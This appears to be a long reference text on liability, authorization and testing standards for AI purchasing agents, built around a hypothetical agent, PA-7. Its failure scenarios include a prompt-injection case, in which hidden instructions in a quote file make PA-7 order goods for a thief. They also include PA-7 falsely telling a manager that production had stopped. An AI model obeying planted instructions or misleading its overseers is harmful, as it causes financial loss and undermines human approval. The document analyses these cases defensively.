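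In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but the tribunal rejected that defense because the airline never produced them. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

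China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025. A man asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university campus. It gave him false information, insisted it was correct, and promised him RMB 100,000 if it was wrong. He sued the provider for RMB 9,999. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the promise didn't bind the provider and that the man couldn't reasonably rely on it. The provider had displayed clear warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy, and the man hadn't shown actual harm.

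The two decisions can be reconciled because the chatbots had different roles. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, whereas the Chinese provider had given its chatbot no role in offering compensation. PA-7 is more like Air Canada's chatbot, because the manufacturer set it up to place orders with approved suppliers.

The most important case about an agent that takes actions is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts, Amazon complained that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under federal and California laws against unauthorized computer access. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March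 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August.

The ruling depended on how the assistant worked. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser on the user's computer communicated with Amazon, and the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court concluded that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon, with the assistant's help. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

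Providers may still be responsible in some cases. The court limited its ruling to computer access and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. ZwillGen, a law firm, also notes that under the ruling a developer could still count as the one accessing a site if it controls the agent closely enough. This might apply to PA-7's vendor, because PA-7 runs on the vendor's machines and contacts suppliers from there.

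No court has yet decided a dispute like the manufacturer's, where an agent made a purchase beyond its limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes Anthropic's filing for its public offering, in which Anthropic says it is unclear when an agent's actions could bind the user or company deploying it. Anthropic also warns that it could face claims over its agents even if a customer configured or supervised them. California sued OpenAI over the developer's own conduct in November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

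### Four failures of the purchasing agent

#### A limit the supplier could see

The manufacturer has told Supplier B about the €2,000 limit, and Supplier B has agreed to issue a challenge for any larger order. A fault in the supplier's ordering system lets PA-7's €3,500 order through without a challenge.

The head of procurement argues that PA-7 had no authority and Supplier B knew it. Supplier B replies that the token was valid and the manufacturer's gateway had signed the order. The vendor points out that PA-7 relied on Supplier B to ask for approval, as the two companies had agreed. The model's developer says it sold a general-purpose model, not a spending control.

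The manufacturer has the strongest case. A supplier that knows about a limit can hardly claim it reasonably believed PA-7 could exceed it. The deciding evidence is records showing that Supplier B received the limit before it accepted the order and that nobody approved that order. Supplier B would have a better case if the manufacturer had paid for similar orders before, because Supplier B might then reasonably believe that the limit no longer applied.

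The manufacturer's later conduct could still bind it to the order. If the head of procurement learns what happened and has the bearings installed anyway, that probably ratifies the order. A warehouse worker who unpacks them without knowing about the missing approval doesn't ratify it.

#### A limit the supplier could not see

PA-7 has spent €19,400 this month, but the manufacturer's ledger lost one order and shows only €17,500. PA-7 orders another €1,900 worth of bearings, bringing the real total to €21,300.

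Supplier B received an ordinary order from an approved customer and couldn't see the monthly total. The manufacturer almost certainly has to honor the order, because it opened the account and had paid for many similar orders. A company can't enforce a private limit against a supplier that has no reason to know about it.

The remaining dispute is between the manufacturer and whoever supplied the ledger. If the vendor supplied it, the head of procurement will argue that the software was faulty, and the vendor will point to its contract. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for the products' actions and required users to cover claims arising from their use. The model's developer has an easy defense, because the model didn't cause the fault. Comparing the ledger with the suppliers' order records would show which order went missing and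 when.

The loss may be small. If the factory needs the bearings anyway, exceeding the budget has cost it very little. If not, it may be able to return them for a small fee.

#### A malicious document

PA-7 reads a quote from an unknown company. The file contains hidden instructions to order €1,900 worth of bearings from Supplier B for delivery to a rented warehouse. PA-7 places the order, and the thief collects the bearings and disappears.

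The head of procurement compares this to a forged order, because nobody at the manufacturer wanted it. Supplier B replies that PA-7 placed the order with its own key, so nothing was forged, and that the manufacturer chose to let PA-7 read files from strangers. The vendor says it warned customers about such attacks. The model's developer says nobody knows how to prevent them reliably.

That last argument also works against the developer, the vendor and the manufacturer. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that when a kind of harm is foreseeable, a company can't escape responsibility by saying it didn't foresee the exact form the harm would take. If everyone knows that documents can hijack agents, a careful company limits what a hijacked agent can do.

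If the order looked normal, the manufacturer will probably bear the loss rather than Supplier B. But if Supplier B had never shipped to the warehouse and its contract required a check on new addresses, Supplier B should bear some or all of the loss. A copy of the file as PA-7 received it would show that this was a hijacking and not a stolen key, and Supplier B's record of the address would show whether it had reason to question it.

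English courts might divide such a loss among several careless parties. The UK taskforce sees no reason in principle why a party couldn't be liable for materially contributing to harm from AI, even if its carelessness alone wouldn't have caused the harm. Courts could also reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant was negligent too.

#### A misleading summary

PA-7 falsely tells the plant manager that the production line has stopped for lack of bearings. The manager then approves a genuine request for the €7,500 order, which shows the correct price and quantity.

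Supplier B has the easiest case of the four. A person with the right to approve the order did so, and Supplier B said nothing false. The manufacturer can't undo the purchase just because its own software misled its manager.

The head of procurement may have a claim against the vendor for the false story. The vendor will argue that the manager saw an accurate description and could have phoned the maintenance department. The model's developer will point to its warnings about errors, since such warnings helped the provider in the Hangzhou case. The outcome will depend on the copy of the manager's screen and PA-7's earlier messages. If only the copy of the screen survives, it will look as though the manager simply made a bad decision.

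The timing of the approval also matters. If a fault had let PA-7 place the order first and then ask for approval with the same false story, the manager's approval might not count as ratification, because the manager would have lacked full knowledge of the facts.

### Unauthorized consumer payments

Consumers have protections that the manufacturer lacks, but these may not cover an agent that overspends. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that in the US, the result could depend on how the agent paid:

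- If the money came straight from a bank account, Regulation E applies. It presumes that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent did something the consumer didn't intend.
- If the agent used a credit card, Regulation Z applies. The payment is authorized if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. The law also lets consumers dispute some purchases of goods.

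Either way, the shopper could have trouble getting the bank to treat the £250 as an unauthorized payment. The shopper would do better to return the shoes or complain to the agent's provider. These rules assume that people know who they are giving their credentials to and can judge how that person will behave, which is much harder with an AI agent.

In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment under the payment services directive, PSD2. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank's record that someone used the customer's credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. But the shopper asked the agent to buy shoes, so a court would have to decide whether that consent covered a purchase above the limit. A signed mandate with a maximum price would be much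 better evidence than the shopper's recollection.

### Public rules on oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The companies must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

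PA-7 probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list includes screening job applicants but not buying spare parts. Even high-risk agents don't have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act helps establish who must supervise an agent, but it doesn't determine who pays Supplier B. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability and then dropped it, so who pays depends mainly on contracts and national law.

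Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that companies limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and give users the information and training they need. It also advises companies to divide responsibilities between their own teams and outside parties such as model developers, and to check that human approval still works in practice.

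The framework is voluntary, but it fits PA-7 better than the EU rules do because it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. The manufacturer could follow it by writing down which duties belong to the head of procurement and which to the vendor. Supplier B wouldn't know whether the manufacturer had done this.

### The proposal for a legal layer

*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) argues that technical standards and existing law leave a "legal attribution gap". For every act by an agent, it wants answers to six questions: for whom the agent acts, with what authority, whether that person has the legal capacity to act, what rights and obligations follow, how anyone can enforce them, and who is liable for harm. Its proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would work roughly like this for PA-7:

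1. The manufacturer registers PA-7 in an independent public registry, which links it to a legal person.
2. It attaches a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can evaluate, with PA-7's limits and the laws that apply.
3. PA-7 presents a "legal envelope" to Supplier B, containing proof of its authority.
4. A "legal interlock" checks the order against the instrument and blocks it if it breaks a rule.
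5. A control system records the result and shows whether PA-7's authority is still valid.

The proposal is right that uncertainty about liability causes problems. Banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because no standard establishes who is liable when an agent goes wrong. Courts are also slow. Moffatt flew in November 2022 and won CA$650.88 in February 2024, a period in which an agent could place thousands of orders.

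But software can answer only some of the six questions when an order arrives. It can look up the registered person and compare the price with a limit. It can't determine whether Supplier B's belief was reasonable or whether a manager had enough information to ratify an order, because those answers depend on evidence that people may not have yet. The UK taskforce takes nearly the opposite view to AULA's. It says existing contract and negligence law can handle most harm from AI. But Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce's statement leaves out how AI forms contracts. The statement therefore doesn't settle a dispute over PA-7's orders.

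AULA would have helped with only some of PA-7's failures. An interlock would have stopped the €3,500 order. It would have stopped the order that broke the monthly limit only if it had a more accurate total than the ledger. The €1,900 order from the malicious document was within both spending limits, so the interlock would have needed a rule about delivery addresses to stop it. The order the plant manager approved would have passed because the approval was genuine.

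The envelope could also create a problem if it mistakenly showed a €5,000 limit. Supplier B could argue that PA-7 had apparent authority to spend that much because the manufacturer had told Supplier B that it could. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges this question but doesn't examine it.

The manufacturer and its approved suppliers could get most of the benefit from a signed mandate, an owner binding and a contract that sets out who bears which losses. A public registry would be more useful between companies that have never dealt with each other. The evidence so far doesn't show how much it would help, because simulations comparing AULA with current methods were still running when the paper came out. The paper also acknowledges that the benefits depend on how many participants register.

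### The owner as a scapegoat

Naming an owner could give the manufacturer someone to blame for failures that person couldn't have prevented. Suppose the vendor replaces PA-7's model overnight without telling anyone, and by morning PA-7 has ordered €15,000 worth of the wrong parts. The manufacturer disciplines the head of procurement, whose name is in the register. The vendor keeps its contract, and nobody investigates the update.

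The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but a moral one protects the technology by letting the nearest person take the blame. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the responsible person as liable for the agent's acts "but absent when it acts". The plant manager is present for approvals but is in a similar position, because experiments suggest that people miss many bad requests even when they review each one.

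The usual reply is that each party should answer for what it controls. The head of procurement can set PA-7's limits, choose its suppliers and shut it down, and should answer for those decisions. The vendor should answer for its updates, the model's developer for how it trained and tested the model, and Supplier B for ignoring a limit it knew about. After the overnight update, the head of procurement would still have to stop PA-7 and help explain what happened, but the vendor would be to blame.

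This rule works well for assigning blame but poorly for deciding who pays. Nobody in the transaction may have had enough control to prevent a new kind of attack, yet someone still has to bear the loss. Companies can also design their systems to make it look as if the company has less control. After the Perplexity ruling, Wilson Sonsini advised operators of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their tools use. The advice may be legally sound, but moving the connection to the user's computer doesn't give the user more control over the agent's decisions.

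Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* offers a better starting point for deciding who pays. Agency law lets people act through others but prevents them from escaping the consequences of choosing to do so. The manufacturer chose to use PA-7 and benefits when it works, so it should normally pay an innocent supplier. It can then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor caused the loss and their contract or the law allows it. The head of procurement shouldn't have to pay personally for an honest mistake, although company officers can be personally liable for breaching their own legal duties.

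It is fair to hold an owner accountable only if the owner has the power to do the job. The head of procurement should be able to refuse an update, lower a limit and suspend PA-7 without asking the department that wants the orders. The vendor should have to give notice of changes and hand over its logs after a failure. If the manufacturer won't grant those powers, it should name someone more senior who already has them as the owner.

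## Writing a standard that can be tested

A company's policy may give the head of procurement the power to suspend PA-7, but the company can only find out whether that power works by suspending PA-7 and checking whether suppliers still accept its orders. A standard needs tests like this one because people can interpret a vague rule to suit themselves. AIMS, for example, requires services to enforce a withdrawal of authority "without undue delay". The manufacturer might consider an hour's delay reasonable while Supplier B considers it negligent.

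They also recommend that companies check compliance by comparing an agent's behavior and logs with the company's own policy. A company whose policy sets no spending limit would pass that check, so an outsider needs a minimum standard that is the same for every company.

### Ten requirements

The list below is this reference's own synthesis of the tasks in the earlier sections. No standards body has adopted it, and figures such as "five minutes" are proposals. A tester would need permission from both companies and would use a copy of PA-7 with the same settings, a stand-in owner and a test account at Supplier B. This setup would prevent the tests from triggering a real shipment of bearings.

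| Requirement | Test | PA-7 passes if | Closest existing specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent has a named owner | Give Supplier B a signed order and ask who answers for the agent | Supplier B can verify that PA-7 is the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer names the owner within a working day | AIMS covers the agent's identity; none requires an owner |
| 2. No owner, no authority | Disable the owner's account and keep sending orders | Supplier B accepts none after five minutes, unless a named deputy has taken over | None |
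| 3. Limits hold | Send orders for €2,000 and €2,000.01, then one dated 1 April | Only the €2,000 order goes through without approval | Rich Authorization Requests and AP2 can express limits; no common format for mandates |
| 4. Totals hold | With €19,000 spent this month, send ten €200 orders at once | Exactly five go through | AP2 budgets, in part |
| 5. Authority never grows | Have a sub-agent that may only request quotes ask to place orders, then ask for a later end date | It gets neither | Biscuit; transaction tokens, except for the end date |
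| 6. Withdrawal reaches everyone | Withdraw PA-7's authority while its sub-agents keep sending requests | Suppliers accept nothing after five minutes, and the manufacturer can list the orders already under way | AIMS, without a time limit |
| 7. An approval fits one action | Get approval for a €7,500 order, then send it as €7,501 | Supplier B refuses it | Transaction Authorization Challenge, an individual draft |
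| 8. The approver is entitled to approve | Have the buyer approve the buyer's own order, and have PA-7 falsely report a click on "allow" | Neither produces a token | AIMS rules out local confirmation; none defines who may approve |
| 9. Records lead to a person | Pick an order at random, alter one of its records, and ask an auditor to trace it | Within a working day, the auditor finds the request, mandate and approver, and notices the alteration | AIMS and the audit architecture, in part |
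| 10. A failed check means no | Disconnect the ledger and send an order | The gateway holds the order | AP2, for conditions that the software doesn't recognize |

The requirements on ownership have the least support. In July, the IETF held a session on whether to start a working group on agent communication. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Naveed Ihsanullah said that sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether anyone planned to cover a "durable owner", but the draft minutes record no answer.

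Records have better support, but the existing rules leave out the approver. Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident records in which every audit event includes the agent, the user or system it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and a reference number. Because the approver isn't on this list, the manufacturer could record everything on it and still fail the tracing test.

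Some of the tests are easy to run badly. Suppose PA-7's tokens last an hour and suppliers check only the expiry time. If the tester withdraws PA-7's authority at a random moment, there is an 8% chance (5 in 60) that the token has less than five minutes left, in which case PA-7 passes a test it should fail. With ten-minute tokens, the chance is 50%. The tester should withdraw the authority just after PA-7 gets a new token. A €1 test order every ten seconds would then show when suppliers stopped accepting orders.

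The €7,501 order tests Supplier B, because Supplier B has to refuse it. A certificate for PA-7 alone would prove little, so a standard has to cover relying services as well as agents. If the manager had approved "up to €7,650" to allow for delivery charges, the tester would send an order for €7,651.

None of the tests measures whether approvers pay attention. A standard could require companies to test their managers with planted errors and disclose the result, but for now any pass mark would be a guess.

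### Levels by consequence

A calendar assistant shouldn't have to meet all ten requirements. Three levels would probably be enough:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Calendar assistant for one person | PA-7 | Agent that sends bank transfers |
| **Typical bad outcome** | A missed meeting | Thousands of euros of unwanted parts | Money that nobody can recover |
| **Requirements** | 1, 3, 6 and 9 | All ten | All ten, plus two approvers for large payments |
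| **Time to withdraw authority** | One hour | Five minutes | Before the next payment |
| **Who runs the tests** | The owner or the software's maker | The owner, with suppliers free to repeat them | An independent tester |

At level 3, even five minutes is too long, because an agent that sends €10,000 every ten seconds could send €300,000 in that time. The bank or gateway therefore has to check the agent's authority before each payment.

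The level should depend on what an agent's permissions allow, not on what its owner uses it for. A calendar assistant that can also send email could forward a confidential contract to a stranger, so it belongs at level 2. A tester can check the permissions from the agent's access tokens without trusting the owner's description. The rule also gives the owner a reason to remove permissions the agent doesn't need.

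An assistant with access to a clinic's calendar should be at level 2 or 3 even if it can't spend any money. The calendar shows who has an appointment with which specialist, and nobody can undo the disclosure of that information.

### AIMS and the "assembly gap"

The four routes below differ mainly in how much they would build from scratch. AIMS would build the least. Lombardo, one of its authors, argues that the industry has an "assembly gap", not a standards gap. An agent is a workload (a running piece of software), and companies have been giving workloads identifiers and credentials for years. People who start from scratch reinvent token formats that already work at very large scale.

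For PA-7, AIMS would combine existing parts roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives PA-7 a single identifier, in the format that the WIMSE group is standardizing.
2. A provisioning system checks the software and the machine it runs on, then issues a credential that expires soon and renews automatically.
3. PA-7 uses the credential to get OAuth access tokens. The language model itself never has access to any credentials, so a malicious document can't trick it into revealing them.
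4. If something goes wrong, a shared security signal tells the other systems to reduce or end PA-7's access.

Lombardo's best evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' software log in to their platforms with credentials of this kind instead of permanent keys. That shows the approach works for software calling a platform where its owner is already a customer, but not that a supplier could use it to check a stranger's purchasing agent.

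Some of the parts are also unfinished. According to the IETF notes from the WIMSE group's July meeting, the credential format was still in its final round of comments, and a format for proving possession of a key had made little progress since the previous meeting. One participant opposed adopting AIMS at that stage, saying it mixed up definitions. Another doubted that every agent is a workload and asked whether a program with only an ID and a secret would count. Supporters of adoption included an OpenAI employee who had co-written the draft.

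The group adopted AIMS anyway. Similar work continues elsewhere. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth extensions for access between companies, evidence of consent, and delegation through several agents.

AIMS is the most practical choice for a company that already uses OAuth. But it leaves policy formats and compliance criteria out of scope, so a manufacturer that adopted it would still lack a standard mandate and a pass mark.

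### Two different proposals called AAuth

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, now argues that agents need a different foundation. In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) points out that each OAuth server traditionally gives a client its own ID, which other servers don't recognize. This worked when a developer could register a program with every service in advance, but an agent may discover a service in the middle of a task.

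Under AAuth, PA-7 would have its own identifier and key, which any supplier could check without registering it first. A "person server" would represent the manufacturer. A purchase might go like this:

1. PA-7 writes a "mission", a plain-language description of what it intends to do. A person at the manufacturer discusses and approves it through the person server, and nobody can change the text afterwards.
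2. PA-7 sends Supplier B a signed request. Supplier B replies with a signed statement of the access that the request needs.
3. PA-7 takes this statement to the person server, which considers it in light of the mission and the record of what PA-7 has done so far. It can put questions to a manager.
4. If the answer is yes, the person server issues a token tied to PA-7's key, and PA-7 repeats the request.

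AAuth has no refresh tokens, so each time a token expires, PA-7 has to go back to both Supplier B and the person server, and either can refuse.

Hardt's best argument is that a policy engine can check whether an agent has permission to book flights, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He doubts that companies will ever agree on a machine-readable vocabulary for such judgments, and cites the growing number of incompatible types in Rich Authorization Requests. AAuth instead sends the question to the party that knows the most about the task.

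This makes the outcome harder to test, because the decision-maker, which can be a person or another AI agent, may answer the same question differently another time. A tester could check that the question reached the person server and that PA-7 followed the answer. The tester could check a €2,000 limit only if the manufacturer also enforced it with ordinary code.

Hardt also rejects the rule that authority must shrink at each step. A flight-booking service has to ask a payment processor to charge a card, although its own permission covers only bookings. Hardt is right that the named permissions don't always shrink, and Justin Richer made a similar point at the July session, but this doesn't justify letting the total authority grow. A mandate to book a flight for up to €300 already includes paying €300 for it. The test for requirement 5 should therefore check whether a sub-agent can make the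 principal spend, disclose or commit to anything outside the mandate.

Some of Hardt's criticism of OAuth is overstated. Hardt says MCP gives an agent a different ID at each server, but the preferred ID in MCP is now a web address, which can be the same at every server. Hardt also gives OAuth's easily stolen tokens as a reason to start again, but acknowledges in the same document that DPoP addresses that problem. However, in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that there are "fundamental mismatches" between agents and OAuth 2.0.

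AAuth comes closer than AIMS to meeting the first requirement, ownership. Hardt states that every agent acts for a person who is accountable for it. But the field that identifies the person server is optional, so in AAuth's simplest mode Supplier B would learn only which agent it was dealing with.

Version 10, from August, is an individual draft that expires on 7 February 2027 and lists its working group as "TBD". According to IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Hardt reported three deployments in June and four more on the way. Hardt also advised people whose needs OAuth already meets to keep using it.

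The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) is much narrower. It proposes an OAuth extension for customer-service agents that people reach by phone or text message, where there is no browser for the usual login. Such agents often use one powerful account with access to every customer's data, so if the model confuses two patients, it can send a prescription to the wrong one.

In this design, the agent asks for several personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number. The authorization server issues a token only if all the details match one customer, and the token is for that customer only. If the model turns "April 3rd" into "March 4th", the combination will almost certainly match nobody, and the agent gets no token.

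That is a sensible defense against a confused model, but it does much less against a thief who knows the customer's details. A human employee has to approve riskier actions, and the server shows that employee the agent's reason word for word. The employee also sees the service's description of the permissions, but the agent still writes part of the case for its own request. One section of the draft reads "Details to be filled in", and Rosenberg and White let the draft expire in April 2026.

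Kasselman suggested in June that the two sides may be working on different timescales. Companies need fixes for their current OAuth systems, while replacing that infrastructure could take nearly a decade. For the manufacturer and its approved suppliers, extending OAuth seems clearly better. AAuth has more to offer an agent that buys from shops it has never dealt with, because registering in advance fails there.

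### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's work

The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards, is starting with the problem instead of a protocol. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system can do from what it has a right to do. When nothing enforces the difference, an agent will act up to the limit of its abilities. A human buyer with access to the company's bank account knows not to empty it, but PA-7 needs a control that prevents it from doing so.

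Their best argument is that a shared token format isn't enough. A token simplifies an authority that comes from a contract, a job or a law, and two companies can read the same token differently. The manufacturer might count a replacement motor as "spare parts" while Supplier B does not. The conditions should therefore accompany the authority, and both companies need to interpret them the same way.

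Bucci and Lu also support two of the ten requirements. They would have a system refuse any action it can't verify, even during a network outage, and they want auditors to be able to reconstruct the chain of authority. They raise a complication for the withdrawal test, because a supplier may be processing an order when the manufacturer withdraws PA-7's authority. A standard has to settle in advance whether such an order is valid. The simplest rule would count it as valid if Supplier B accepted it within the five minutes, and would require a record of it.

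The report is version 0.1, marked "Pre-Draft", and its abstract is the placeholder "add text here". A threat model and worked examples are meant to accompany it. The report is useful for deciding what a standard should cover, but nobody can build an ordering system from it.

### NIST's initiative

NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the initiative, which covers interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

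The concept paper on agent identity came out the same month from another part of NIST, its cybersecurity center. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April. Many of the paper's questions match the requirements above:

- How can an agent prove that it has authority for a specific action?
- How can a company give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do?
- How can a human approval be tied to the agent's identity?
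- How can logs be made tamper-proof and link an action back to the person who authorized it?
- What limits the damage after a prompt injection?

NIST proposed to answer them by building working examples in its laboratories from commercial products and publishing a practice guide. The possible examples were agents that help office staff, handle security information or develop software. None involves buying from another company, so the project could help the manufacturer control PA-7 internally but wouldn't help Supplier B decide whether to accept PA-7's orders.

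Galluzzo still called the laboratory project "planned" in the summary of a 10 November talk about the more than 600 responses. Since February, NIST has mainly published the two blog posts and the guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the guidelines as recommendations to US agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. They would help with the withdrawal test, but NIST didn't write them to settle who may approve a purchase.

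Meta Intelligence, a third-party website, reports that NIST planned to release an "AI Agent Interoperability Profile" in the last quarter of 2026, with MCP and A2A as its baseline. There was no sign of a release by early December. No NIST document seems to confirm the date, so the profile may be late, or NIST may never have promised it for 2026.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves the people whom agents harm "dangerously exposed". A testing standard could have the same weakness, since all ten tests could succeed without a victim getting any money back. At a minimum, the owner test should work for an injured outsider as well as for a supplier.

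### Voluntary or mandatory

A voluntary standard can start sooner and is easier to correct. Suppliers can also make it binding without a new law. Supplier B could accept orders above €2,000 only from agents that have passed at level 2, which would give the manufacturer a commercial reason to comply. Card networks already use contracts to impose security rules on shops.

However, developers often skip optional security. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on permanent keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Many of these servers may be experiments that hold nothing valuable, so the figures don't show how companies protect their ordering systems. But they suggest that publishing a better method isn't enough to get people to use it.

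Contracts also protect only the parties to them. If a payments agent sends a pensioner's savings to the wrong account, the pensioner will have had no chance to negotiate the agent's limits. That is a good reason to require level 3 by law and leave levels 1 and 2 to contracts and customer pressure. But a legal duty would need a precise boundary between the levels, because companies would design agents to fall just below it.

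### Who would certify

The vendor could have its product tested once for all 300 customers, but that would cover only what the software can do. The manufacturer's settings determine whether it has named an owner and whether its buyers can approve their own orders. A certificate should therefore have two parts, one for the product and one for each deployment.

For level 2, the owner could run the tests and publish the results, and suppliers could repeat some of them. Self-testing is cheap, and a company that published false results would risk a claim from any supplier that relied on them. For level 3, an independent tester makes more sense. The OpenID Foundation and the FIDO Alliance have experience certifying products against their own standards, but they test whether software follows a specification. Checking that an auditor can trace an order to a manager is closer to the work of an accounting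 firm.

An independent tester is still paid by the company it tests and may want to be hired again. One remedy is to let relying services submit complaints and to publish how often the agents a tester certified later fail. Certificates also go out of date. If the vendor replaces PA-7's model, any control that depends on the model's judgment needs a new test. The €7,501 test should give the same result, because Supplier B's ordinary code does the checking.

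### Small and open-source developers

Suppose a full test takes two days and costs €2,400. That is 1% of the €240,000 that PA-7 may spend in a year, but the expense would probably end a free calendar tool that one person maintains in the evenings. Most duties should therefore fall on whoever deploys an agent. A volunteer who publishes a tool doesn't own the agents that strangers build with it, and can't name their owners or switch them off.

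The developer's part could be small, such as documenting which permissions the tool needs and supporting credentials that expire. A free test program would help more than a long document, because developers could run it whenever they changed their code.

The choice of protocol affects small developers too. AIMS relies on systems for issuing and renewing credentials that a large company may already have but a hobbyist doesn't. Hardt designed AAuth so that a service can start by checking signatures and add the rest later, and so that people can publish an agent's details as ordinary files on a free web host. But the AAuth draft contradicts itself. One passage allows an agent to issue its own identity token, and another requires a separate provider to issue it. Which rule applies determines whether someone running one agent on a home computer has to sign up with a company first.

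### Fixing the design too early

The subject is unsettled. At the July session, participants supported forming a working group with the proposed charter by 154 to 51, but rejected the charter's initial scope by 124 to 38. While 137 were willing to write or review documents, only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. Stephen Farrell suggested waiting until somebody else had shown that agents could pass complicated authorization information safely.

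The proposal illustrates the risk. Its supporters wanted a new layer for managing sessions between agents. One participant pointed out that the next version of MCP was about to remove sessions, which it did five days later. The two uses of "session" weren't quite the same, but a standard that depended on the older MCP design would have been out of date almost immediately.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because people are already giving agents their passwords, and companies that build their own approval systems will be reluctant to replace them. The ten requirements avoid some of the risk of setting a standard too early because they specify results instead of technology. For example, "Supplier B refuses the €7,501 order" doesn't depend on OAuth, AAuth or any particular token, so it will still make sense if something better replaces them. The figures are more likely to become outdated. Five minutes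 may be far too long for agents in 2028, so a standard should set a date for reviewing its time limits.

But specifying only results doesn't make two companies' systems compatible. The manufacturer and Supplier B could both pass every test with each other and still be unable to exchange a mandate with a new customer or supplier. Somebody will eventually have to choose a common format, and it would be safer to do that after a few competing formats have been through the same tests.
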